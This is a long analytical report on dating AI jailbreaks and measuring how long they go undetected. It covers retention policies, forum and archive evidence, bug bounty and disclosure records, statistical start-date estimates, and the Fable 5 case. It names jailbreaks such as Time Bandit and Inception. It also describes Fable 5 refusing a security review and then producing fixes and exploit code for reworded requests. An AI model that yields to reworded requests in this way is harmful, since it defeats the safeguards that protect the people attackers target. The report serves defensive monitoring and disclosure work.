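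OpenAI has similar options for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models:

| Arrangement in November 2026 | What the developer has to search |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for covered models | Prompts and answers for at least 30 days |
| Anthropic, interim zero retention | Probably only classifier results |
| Anthropic, customer-held logs | Automated analysis of logs in the customer's storage |
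| OpenAI, API default | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Automated analysis of logs in the customer's storage |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs that staff can't read unless the law requires it |

Anthropic's 30-day retention period is a minimum, while OpenAI's is normally a maximum. OpenAI can keep logs longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, for particular models, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read content that its classifiers flag. This could help it catch the next use of a jailbreak, but would not recover conversations from before the change.

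Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. Sampling, like poor recall, makes a search miss some uses of a jailbreak. If a developer kept 1% of conversations and its search found 40% of the relevant ones in that sample, its overall recall would be 0.4%. For a jailbreak used 50 times a day, the earliest use it found would come, on average, about five days after the first use. For a jailbreak used once every two days, the gap would be about 500 days, so the developer would probably find nothing.

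The search can't cover conversations from customers with zero retention. If those customers account for a fifth of traffic, that fifth is missing from the logs, and it is not a random sample of all traffic. If only one of those customers used a jailbreak, even a thorough search of the logs would find no uses of it.

### The case against longer retention

Longer retention would make some rarely used jailbreaks easier to find. If someone uses a jailbreak once a month on average and the search has a recall of 0.4, searching a 30-day log has about a 33% chance of finding at least one use. For a 90-day log, the chance is about 70%. But the developer would also store three times as many conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

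Businesses have practical reasons to object to mandatory retention. In its September announcement, Anthropic said that many customers must control who sees privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports. If another company starts storing their data, they may have to notify all their own customers and change contracts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) similarly argues that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and their commitments to the people they serve.

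Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". According to a headline on TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 over the issue. If customers take sensitive work to another developer, the first developer's logs will be more complete, but the world's exposure to jailbreaks will be no better understood.

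Stored conversations are also a security risk, because a thief could get business secrets, working jailbreaks and the dangerous answers they produced. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that by default none of the company's staff can read retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. A hit from a jailbreak search would presumably count as a flag. These controls reduce the risk from curious or careless staff, but a longer retention period still leaves more to steal.

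To help estimate when a jailbreak was first used, a developer that detects one could preserve the remaining logs of the accounts that used it and delete everyone else's on schedule. This seems easier to defend than keeping all logs for longer. Anthropic's rules already allow it to keep data under a safety investigation for more than 30 days. Preservation can't recover logs that have already expired, so it works best if the developer acts on the day of detection.

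### Storing less than the whole conversation

A developer could also delete the text and keep something derived from it, such as hashes, embeddings or classifier scores. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that a system can't detect behaviour across time unless it retains some information.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. An ordinary hash of a whole prompt matches only an identical prompt, so it would miss the same jailbreak used with a different payload. A developer could instead hash many short, overlapping pieces of each prompt and later compare those hashes with hashes of pieces of a known jailbreak. This would find lightly edited copies, but it would also let anyone with the hashes guess a phrase and check whether a customer had used it.

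Embeddings are more useful for this search because they can match reworded versions of a jailbreak. But someone with access to an embedding can sometimes reconstruct much of the original text, so a developer that kept embeddings for years would have to protect them almost as carefully as the conversations.

Classifier scores are the least informative records. Anthropic keeps safety classifier results even for some customers with zero retention, but the scores come from the classifiers that the jailbreak got past, and the developer can't run a better classifier on text it has deleted. The pattern of scores might still help. A long run of high scores from one account, followed by a sudden drop, could mark the day its owner found a jailbreak that worked, or the day they gave up and asked about something else.

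All of these can suggest a date, but they can't show that the model complied. Checking that requires the conversation, which the customer usually holds under the new systems. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer. Through its system, OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem, and customers can choose whether to share more.

It isn't clear whether either company can search old customer-held logs for a newly discovered jailbreak, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of its rolling window. If the companies can search these logs, they could be better for dating jailbreaks than logs kept under the 30-day rule, because a bank may keep its own records for years. The customer would still have to cooperate, and it has good reason to if an employee misused the model or a thief stole its credentials, but no reason to if it is the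 attacker.

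## Dating jailbreaks from public posts and archives

Public posts can help date a jailbreak whose earliest uses are no longer in the developer's logs, or were never logged because the customer had zero retention. If a jailbreak appeared in a post on March 3, somebody had discovered it by then, possibly months earlier.

A post also sets a latest possible date for first use, but only if it shows the jailbreak working on the model in question. In the invented case of a jailbreak detected on day 25, the earliest success in the logs was on day 12. A forum post from day 9 with a genuine screenshot of the model complying would raise the minimum lag from 13 days to 16. A post from day −30 would show only that somebody had the jailbreak before the model's release.

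A post that contains only a prompt is weak evidence that the prompt worked. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested 198 jailbreaks from online communities on nine commercial models, each in 71 altered forms. Only 2.0% of attempts produced clearly harmful content, and another 44.9% produced ambiguous answers. Some of these jailbreaks may have worked when people posted them and stopped working after a fix, or the alterations may have broken them. Running the original prompt on the model version that was live at the time of the post would help show whether it worked then.

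Public collections of conversations are better evidence because they include the model's reply. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) pooled several of these and counted a jailbreak as successful if an automated toxicity score reached 0.5 for both the user's side and the model's. That test could miss politely worded instructions for something dangerous, so a person should read the earliest candidate conversations before relying on their dates.

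### Jailbreaks shared in ChatGPT's first year

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers relied mainly on users' own tags to pick out the 1,405 jailbreaks, then checked samples by hand. Most of the 131 groups described earlier were small:

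| Average per group | Groups with fewer than nine prompts (91%) | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sources where it appeared | 2 | 7 |
| Accounts that shared it | 2 | 24 |
| Time over which people shared it | 42 days | 208 days |

Shen and colleagues may be right that effective jailbreaks last longer because people keep sharing and adapting them, but larger groups of posts would span more time even by chance. If posts fell at random within a 250-day period, two posts would be 83 days apart on average, while 24 posts would span an average of 230 days.

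These durations also measure how long prompts were shared, which can differ from how long they worked. One prompt that succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed online for over 240 days. The researchers tested it on March 2023 snapshots of the models, so the result doesn't show it worked on ChatGPT for all of that time.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts, and some groups of prompts appeared only there. An analyst who had watched only the forums that were the main sources in spring would have missed much of what people shared in autumn.

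One group of jailbreak prompts, which researchers named "Anarchy", took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay was probably deliberate, because Discord users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Without access to the Discord servers, an analyst would have dated the jailbreak more than three months too late.

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept posting them for over 100 days. The most prolific, a Discord user, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days. The post history of a persistent user like this is a good place to look for earlier versions of a jailbreak.

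### Dates reconstructed from votes

*JailbreaksOverTime* drew most of its dates from JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded universal jailbreaks and voted on them. The site is no longer maintained, but the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has copies. The researchers used 188 snapshots from February 26 to December 27, 2023, which contained 76 suitable exploits. For each exploit, they subtracted downvotes from upvotes and assumed that the result changed at a steady rate between snapshots.

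They then simulated which jailbreaks people might have used. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks, using one of two rules, chosen with equal probability, for each draw. One rule made the chance of picking a jailbreak proportional to its net votes, to imitate novices who use whatever is well known. The other made it proportional to how fast the votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow trends. This produced 3,000 of the dataset's 3,900 jailbreaks. The other 900 came from Shen and colleagues' collection, which the researchers had relabelled.

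Most of the dates in the dataset are simulated, so they can't show when anyone first used a jailbreak. The simulated dates also start too late because of the peak-day rule described earlier, and the error may be large. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If that is right, any jailbreak that enters the simulation in autumn had already been public for months.

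To find when a jailbreak became public, an analyst should look for the first snapshot of JailbreakChat that contains it. If the jailbreak is missing on March 1 and present on March 9, the site added it sometime in those eight days, and the analyst should report the whole range. The 188 snapshots are 1.6 days apart on average, but they are unevenly spread, and some days have several. JailbreakChat also vetted prompts briefly before listing them, so users uploaded them a little before they appeared on the site.

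Gaps between archive snapshots can grow for reasons unrelated to the site. Deck and Tameez (2025) counted 87% fewer snapshots of 100 news homepages after mid-May 2025 than in the months before (*The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet after a “breakdown” in archiving projects*). If a jailbreak first appears in a snapshot after a long gap, the snapshot's date may only show when archiving resumed. The dates of the page's snapshots before and after the jailbreak appears will reveal such a gap.

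### Missing posts and misleading timestamps

Archives now cover much less of Reddit. Willison (2025), in *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*, noted on August 11, 2025 that the Wayback Machine would lose access to posts, comments and profiles and could archive only the homepage. Reddit said AI companies were scraping its data from the archive, according to Gizmodo's *Reddit Is Blocking the Wayback Machine From Archiving Posts*. The block was still in place in April 2026, when WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) appeared.

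In December 2025 Reddit banned its main jailbreaking forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak. The forum had 13,500 users when Shen and colleagues studied it, and over 229,000 when it was banned, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Posts from its last four months will be especially hard to recover, because Reddit had already blocked the Wayback Machine. Many users moved to Discord, where outsiders can see less.

Reddit's official route for researchers has its own delay. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of chatbot users, lacks posts from the seven months before its data was collected in 2025 because they were unavailable. A developer that relied on such a route after detecting a jailbreak might see no posts from the preceding months. Shen and colleagues got their Reddit posts from two independent collections, Pushshift and ArcticShift. Comparing weekly post counts between such collections is a simple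 way to spot missing data.

Individual posts also disappear, and not at random. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) found that account suspensions were the main reason posts were missing from datasets collected later. People who post jailbreaks are probably suspended more often than most users, especially on X, whose terms have forbidden jailbreaking since January 2026. The best protection is to save posts as they appear. Gasmi and colleagues checked their sources every hour, so they could catch many posts that people later deleted.

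For older material, an analyst can look for traces of deleted posts. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) explains that Reddit marks the text of a missing post "deleted" if the user took it down and "removed" if a moderator did. Several removed posts just before a jailbreak's first visible appearance would suggest that someone had posted it earlier. The replies may still show what the removed posts contained.

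All these losses make a jailbreak look newer than it is. Editing can make it look older, because someone can paste a new jailbreak into an old post. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) notes that Discord users can edit a message at any time, and that readers see an "edited" label but no earlier versions.

Discord timestamps are fairly hard to fake. Discord builds the creation time into each message's ID. Dividing the ID by 2²² and dropping the remainder gives the number of milliseconds since the start of 2015. X builds the time into its post IDs in a similar way, with a different starting date. A link to a Discord message includes the message's ID, so an old link can date a message that no longer exists. Discord also stores the time of an edit. If a message has an edit time, the analyst should use that as the latest possible date for its text, unless an earlier copy survives.

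Closed Discord servers are harder to check. Shen and colleagues looked only at the 20 largest servers that matched the keyword "ChatGPT" on a public directory, and used six of them. An analyst with access to a few servers can remove them from the data and see how much later the estimated dates become. If the dates move by months, as they would for "Anarchy", data from servers that no analyst can access could change the estimates just as much.

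Dates on GitHub, the source of 18% of Gasmi and colleagues' jailbreaks, need more caution. GitHub stores files with Git, software that records a date for each change. The date comes from the contributor's computer, whose clock may be wrong, according to *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023). Contributors can also set the date deliberately. Git keeps one date for when the author made the change and another for when somebody last applied it. Rebasing, a routine way of rearranging a project's history, resets the second date and keeps the first, according to *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022). The first date can therefore be too early and the second too late.

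An investigator can check a commit's claimed date against a record that the contributor doesn't control. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) compared GHArchive, a log of public activity on GitHub, with World of Code, a collection that keeps its copy of a commit even if the project later erases it. Rewriting was common enough that counting only the commits still visible understated the amount of work by about 11%. If an independent log recorded the commit on the claimed day, the date is probably correct.

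Analysts can easily mistake a repost for the original. Searching other platforms for similar wording will often turn up an earlier copy, unless the analyst has already discarded it as a duplicate. Gasmi and colleagues cut 312 prompts to 198 by removing near-duplicates, which makes sense for testing models, but dating a jailbreak depends on keeping the earliest copy.

News reports can introduce dating errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* dates a criminal's first forum post about jailbreaking Claude to March 31, 2026, while a notice from the University of Hong Kong gives March 13. Both rely on the same research by the security company Cato Networks, so one of them may have swapped the digits. The original post would show which date is correct.

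### Jailbreaks that stay private

Public posts and archives are more likely to include jailbreaks that many people have. If each person who has a jailbreak has a 1% chance of posting it publicly, the chance that at least one of them posts it is about 99% when 500 people have it and about 3% when three people do. People planning serious harm also have more reason to keep quiet than people who are showing off.

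Many publicly shared jailbreaks are fairly mild. A survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), found that many people jailbreak chatbots to explore their limits, for entertainment, or to get information the chatbot refuses to give. *JailbreaksOverTime* removed 1,036 of the 2,674 prompts it took from Shen and colleagues' collection because they were role-play stories, often written to get explicit content, that wouldn't work with other requests.

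Gasmi and colleagues rated none of their 198 jailbreaks as high risk, and took this as a sign that severe ones are rare in community forums. This is hard to judge because their scoring cannot rate a secret jailbreak as high risk, however dangerous it is. Harm, sophistication and community adoption each have a weight of 0.33, so a jailbreak with the maximum 100 points for both harm and sophistication, but no adoption, would score 66. High risk starts at 67. Still, the highest score they recorded was 47, so the jailbreaks they found were probably not close to this extreme.

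Obscure jailbreaks can also work well. Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from outside the major groups, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5. Only two of the 16 came from Reddit, the easiest of the platforms to search at the time.

Some jailbreaks show up in underground markets but not on ordinary forums, though often late. The criminal in the Cato research was offering a product built on jailbroken Claude by June 21, 2026, about three months after he posted the tutorial. If he hadn't posted it, the advertisement would have been the first public sign of methods he had been using since at least March.

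Many of these markets are too small to find easily. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (2026) mapped communities on criminal forums from patterns of interaction. On two of the forums, more than 80% of the communities had fewer than 100 users, and the smallest often focused on specialised illegal activities. The study wasn't about jailbreaks, but a monitor that starts with the biggest channels, as Shen and colleagues did, would probably miss groups like these.

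An advertisement doesn't prove that a jailbreak works. ZeroFox found offers of jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 on a Telegram channel, but sellers can exaggerate or lie. Others may sell access to an uncensored open model, which needs no jailbreak. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found users explaining how to build criminal tools from such models. Before using an advertisement to date a jailbreak, an analyst has to establish which model the product runs on, which the seller may have good reason not to disclose.

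## Dating jailbreaks from bug bounties and disclosure reports

Some people who find a jailbreak report it to the developer instead of posting it. Their reports can give better dates than a forum post, because the finder can say when the jailbreak first worked and the developer can check this against its logs. But developers publish very few of these dates, and most of the public ones are for events after the finder made contact.

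### The dates in a report

A complete report would include six dates. The days below are invented for the hypothetical jailbreak that a developer detected on day 25.

| Date | Day | Limit it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Finder's first success | 7 | First use was on this day or earlier |
| Submission | 21 | The developer can't have learned of the jailbreak from this finder any earlier |
| Triage (sorting new reports) | 23 | Someone has read the report, perhaps without trying the jailbreak |
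| Reproduction | 25 | Detection was on this day or earlier |
| Fix | 29 | Exposure ended, if the fix works |
| Publication | 70 | The finder's first success was on this day or earlier |

The logs alone give a minimum lag of 13 days for this jailbreak, and the date of the finder's first success raises that minimum to 18. An analyst with fewer dates could underestimate the lag at 4 days by treating the submission as the first use, or overestimate it at 63 days by treating the publication as the detection.

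The finder's first successful jailbreak counts as a first use only if it was against the deployed model and not a test copy. Its date is also the hardest to trust. In the rules for its public bounty on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes, Anthropic tells security researchers not to exploit a flaw more than they need to to prove it exists, so someone who had been using a jailbreak for a month would have a reason to give a later date. That bounty covers infrastructure and code, and Anthropic asks people to email jailbreaks separately. Bounty participants must open accounts with a HackerOne address and label their requests. If a developer required the same of people looking for jailbreaks, it could find their first success in its own logs, provided they reported it before the logs expired.

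Triage dates are less useful because a developer can acknowledge a report long before anyone there recognises that the jailbreak works. Anthropic, for example, promises bounty participants an acknowledgement within three business days.

### What each programme publishes

| Record | Public dates | Missing dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounties | When some programmes opened and closed | Apparently all dates of individual reports |
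| OpenAI's bounties | When testing opened and closed | Apparently all dates of individual reports |
| 0DIN disclosures | Disclosure and publication | First success, submission, reproduction, fix |
| CERT/CC notes | Notice to each company, publication | First success, reproduction, fix |

Anthropic's bounties have often tested safeguards before release. In spring 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of classifiers it had not yet deployed. Any success came before customers could have used the jailbreak on the finished system, so its date sets no limit on the date of first use. When that programme ended in May, Anthropic also began accepting reports from people who had seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on public forums. These people may not know when the jailbreak first worked, so the date of the forum post is better evidence of first use than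 the date of the report.

The HackerOne programme that Anthropic launched when Fable 5 returned is more relevant to the detection lag because it covers cybersecurity jailbreaks of a deployed model. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock, which should shorten the time between submission and detection.

OpenAI has a similar private programme for biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) extended to all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a finder would need permission to publish the date of a first success. OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes many minor jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model rude or produce information that is easy to find with a search engine.

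0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Analytical Log Forensics" Tactic* gives a disclosure date of February 23, 2026 and a publication date of February 26. The finder is anonymous, and only customers can see the full prompts. It isn't clear whether the disclosure date is when 0DIN told the developers or when the finder told 0DIN. The report also gives the same two dates for eight models from five companies, although the jailbreak's scores on them ranged from 27 to 100. Only two models reached 70, the threshold for drugs and weapons in 0DIN's own bounty, so it's debatable whether the other six had a successful use that could be dated.

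CERT/CC's notes are the most informative of these records because they date the notice to each company. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak known as Time Bandit. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024 and published the note 45 days later. It also reproduced the jailbreak, but didn't say when. ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its policies and then answered it anyway. A jailbreak like that may be easier to trace because the developer's systems flagged the conversations, even though they failed to stop them.

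The CERT/CC note of April 25, 2025 covers a jailbreak called Inception that worked on several companies' models. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek on March 6, Meta on March 18, and X on April 8. If someone had started using Inception on OpenAI's and X's models on the same day, and each company had learned of it only from its notice, it would have gone undetected at X for at least 33 days longer than at OpenAI. Only DeepSeek's reply has a date, March 27. According to the note, various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but it doesn't identify them or date the changes.

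In its June briefing, CNAS proposed that two US government bodies run a standing process to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce them and test them on models from across the industry. The process is meant to judge risk, but it would also provide dates, independent of the developer, for when each jailbreak was submitted and reproduced.

### The dates of the Fable 5 jailbreak

The best-documented recent case, in which Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, lacks two of the most important dates. Nobody has published the day the researchers first succeeded. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon "promptly notified" Anthropic, but Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, writes that it is unclear when Amazon first made contact.

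Other events narrow the range. Anthropic released the model on June 9. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials on June 11, so the researchers had succeeded by then. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes officials talking to Anthropic for hours early on June 12. In its statement that day, Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report it believed had prompted the government's order.

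| Event | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| First use on Fable 5 | June 9 | June 11 |
| Detection by Anthropic | June 9 | June 12 |
| End of public access | June 12, about 10pm | June 12, about 10pm |

The lag was therefore between almost zero and about three days. The strict reading's date for detection, after June 12, seems too late because the company had evidently seen the technique work by then, even if it thought the result unimportant.

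This estimate is narrow only because the model was new. If Amazon had found the same jailbreak in a model released 300 days earlier, with the same gaps in the record, the lag could be anywhere from zero to about 303 days.

Similar requests probably worked on earlier models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. But it also said that other public models could do so without any bypass. Where no safeguard blocked the request, no jailbreak occurred, so there is no period of exploitation to estimate.

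### Whether Amazon had found a jailbreak

The main public description of Amazon's paper comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but fixed it when asked. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the fixes.

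Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help, and that no developer could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter opposing the export controls and noting that other models could do similar work.

However, Fable 5 had refused a request and then given much of the same information to people who worded it differently. Kahn explains that the model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the fixes to locate the flaws. In one case the model also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Officials thought Anthropic was too dismissive. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company initially refused to do anything, while a source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue.

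Anthropic's later account of what its classifiers should block partly supports both sides. It lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign, but says that Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. So the fixes alone probably weren't a jailbreak, while the exploit code probably was, though a minor one. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Moussouris was also partly right about the drawbacks of a fix, since the new classifier interrupts more harmless coding.

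A report that turns out not to describe a jailbreak has no lag and should be left out of any dataset of lags. But keeping only severe jailbreaks could wrongly exclude some of the longest lags, because a jailbreak that goes unnoticed for a year may look harmless by the time the developer rates it. Anthropic's draft severity scale compares what a jailbreak provides with the tools available at the time of assessment. In its example, a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021, is serious if no other tool can find the flaw yet, but scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

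### Delays before and after the report

Someone who finds a jailbreak may delay reporting it in the hope of a larger reward. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its payment for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Someone who had withheld a GPT-5.5 jailbreak since May could have earned twice as much by reporting it in the 18 days before GPT-5.5 left the programme.

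Waiting is risky, however, because the GPT-5.5 programme had originally promised the full reward only to the first finder. If p is the chance that somebody else reports first, and the finder knows that the reward will double, waiting is worth it on average only if:

(1 − p) × $50,000 > $25,000

This means p must be below one half. Finders probably didn't know about the increase in advance, and there's no public evidence that anyone waited for it. But finders may now expect OpenAI to raise rewards again.

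Reward rules can also encourage people to wait until they have several findings before reporting any. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI gave smaller awards at its discretion, so a team whose prompt worked on six questions had a good reason to keep working. If that prompt also worked on the public model, its first use could have been weeks before the report.

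A bounty programme's schedule can delay a report even if the finder is in a hurry. Applications for the GPT-5 bounty opened on August 25, 2025, but testing didn't begin until September 16, so a finder who already had a jailbreak by then had to wait at least 22 days after applications opened to submit it. For GPT-5.5, testing ran from April 28 to July 27, 2026, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Several successes in the first week of testing might only mean that people had been waiting for the programme to open.

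After reporting a jailbreak, researchers commonly give the developer 30–90 days to respond before they publish. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) notes that venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics have required such a procedure since April 2025. Because the developer already knows about the jailbreak during this embargo, an analyst who has only the publication date will put detection a month or more too late.

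Researchers sometimes announce a jailbreak but withhold the details. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early paper on why safety training fails, left out the prompts for its strongest attacks after sharing preliminary results with OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't necessarily lengthen the lag before detection, because the developers can ask for the prompts. The lag continues if a finder announces a jailbreak without giving the developer a way to reproduce it. The finder could at least publish a hash of the prompt, which would later prove that they had it by that date.

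### A jailbreak that Anthropic had marked resolved

The researcher in the Greek news story about a "resolved" jailbreak is evidently David Kuszmar, whom CERT/CC credits with reporting Inception and Time Bandit. iGuRu.gr reports that he described seven jailbreaks in July 2026, two of which worked on Claude. He says he tried Inception again a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing in November and that it still worked.

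CERT/CC notified Anthropic about Inception in March 2025, more than 16 months before Kuszmar (2026) described his findings for a general audience in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* that July. The new test therefore came about 20 months after Anthropic was notified, although it came only four months after the July article.

CERT/CC's note, last revised in April 2025, lists Anthropic's status as "unknown" and includes no statement from the company, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic ever fixed the jailbreak.

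Even if Kuszmar's account is right, Anthropic released many models during those 20 months, and the jailbreak may have stopped working on some of them, so 20 months isn't the lag for any one model. The lag for whichever model he tested in November can't have started before that model's release. The 2025 notice doesn't count as detection on that newer model, because Anthropic would have had to try the old prompts again to know that they worked on it. A developer could avoid this kind of lag by running every previously reported jailbreak against each new model before release.

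### Why a finder's date can't stand in for an attacker's

A bounty report can date a researcher's success, but the first harmful use could have come earlier or later.

An attacker may succeed before a bounty hunter does, because a bounty requires a stronger jailbreak than the attacker needs. To win the full GPT-5.5 reward, a bounty hunter needed one prompt that got the model to answer all five questions from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. Someone planning a crime may need only one answer, can spend a long conversation getting it, and may not care about triggering moderation on a stolen account. OpenAI might pay little or nothing for such a jailbreak, so a bounty hunter doesn't have much reason to submit it.

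Attackers may also discover a jailbreak later than bounty participants do, or never. OpenAI's bounty participants are vetted specialists, and some of what they find may be too difficult for most criminals. If a specialist finds a jailbreak on day 10 and the developer fixes it on day 12, there may have been no harmful use. Quick bounty reports therefore don't show that attackers exploited those jailbreaks for only a few days. Bounty conversations are more useful for testing monitors, since the developer knows which ones contain attacks.

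### Duplicate reports

A duplicate is a report of a jailbreak that the developer already knows about. In its public bounty program, Anthropic pays only for the first report it can reproduce, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. These rules make sense for payment, but a developer that also ignored the later reports when dating a jailbreak could miss its earliest use.

Suppose that in the invented case a second finder submits the same jailbreak on day 24, three days after the first finder, but had first succeeded with it on day 4, three days before the first finder did. The minimum lag rises from 18 days to 21. Developers should therefore ask for the date of first success even when they aren't going to pay for the report.

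Duplicate reports show how easy a jailbreak is to find. If two people independently report it within a week of each other, others have probably found it without reporting it. With enough reports, the developer can use the overlap between different people's findings to help estimate how many jailbreaks remain unreported. The developer first has to check that the reports are independent and belong to the same jailbreak family.

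A lack of duplicate reports is weak evidence that a jailbreak is rare. If a bounty program pays only the first person to report a jailbreak, someone who suspects they are second may not bother, and after the developer fixes it, later researchers can't find it. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives its lowest discoverability score to a technique that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. But other people may already have found a jailbreak that its reporter keeps confidential.

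It isn't clear whether there were duplicate reports of the Fable 5 jailbreak. CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, and Axios reported that at least five other companies had called officials. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If those companies each found it independently within three days of release, it was easy to find, and people who didn't intend to report it had probably found it too. If they were only passing on what they had heard from Amazon, their calls aren't evidence that anyone else had found it.

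## Estimating a start date earlier than the first recorded use

The time between confirmed uses gives some idea of how long people had been using a jailbreak before the earliest one. If a search finds a use about every two days, the jailbreak could easily have been in use two days before the earliest hit, but if it had been in use for two months before, the search would probably have found some of those uses. Palaeontologists and epidemiologists have methods for this problem, because nobody records the arrival of a species or the first infection in an epidemic either.

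### The spacing of known uses

The oldest fossil of a species at a site is almost certainly younger than the species' arrival there. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates for Ends of Local Taxon Ranges*, showed how to estimate the arrival from the positions of the fossils. They assumed that the fossils lie at random within the species' time at the site, with the same average density throughout. For a jailbreak with n known uses over a span of R days, their formulas become:

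best estimate of the start = R ÷ (n − 1) days before the earliest known use

95% limit = R × (0.05^(−1/(n − 1)) − 1) days before the earliest known use

The best estimate of the start date is one average gap before the earliest recorded use. If a search finds 11 uses over 20 days, the gaps average two days, so the estimated start is two days before the earliest use, and the 95% limit is about seven days before it.

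Gingerich and Uhen give a simple argument for the limit in *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges*, where they needed it to date the origin of early whales. The latest use marks the end of the period, which leaves ten others. If people had been using the jailbreak for 27 days, each of those ten would have had a 20-in-27 chance of falling in the last 20 days. The chance that all ten did so is (20/27)^10, or about 5%, and it would be smaller for a longer period.

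The limit depends heavily on the number of uses. For a span of 20 days:

| Known uses | Best estimate, days before the earliest | 95% limit, days before the earliest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 380 |
| 3 | 10 | 69 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 11 | 2 | 7 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

With only two or three recorded uses, the model's release date will often limit the start date more tightly than the formula does. In the invented case of a jailbreak detected on day 25, the model came out on day 0 and one finder had succeeded by day 4, so estimating an earlier start could add at most four days to the lag.

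The formulas estimate when the jailbreak came into use, which is slightly different from when it was first used. A species can live somewhere for a long time without leaving a fossil, but the first use of a jailbreak is one of the events the search looks for. If the search found every use, the earliest hit would be the first use and would need no correction. With a recall of 0.4, the search misses 60% of uses, so the average correction is 60% of the average gap, or 1.2 days in the example instead of two.

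As with any log search, the start date is credible only if a long stretch of logs without hits comes before the earliest one.

*Darknet-Based Inference of Internet Worm Temporal Characteristics* (Wang, Chen and Chen, 2010) applies the same best estimate to worms, which are malware that spreads by itself from computer to computer. An infected computer sends out probes to find new victims, and some of these probes reach a "darknet", a monitored block of unused internet addresses. The paper estimates when each computer became infected by subtracting its average gap between probes from the time of its first observed probe.

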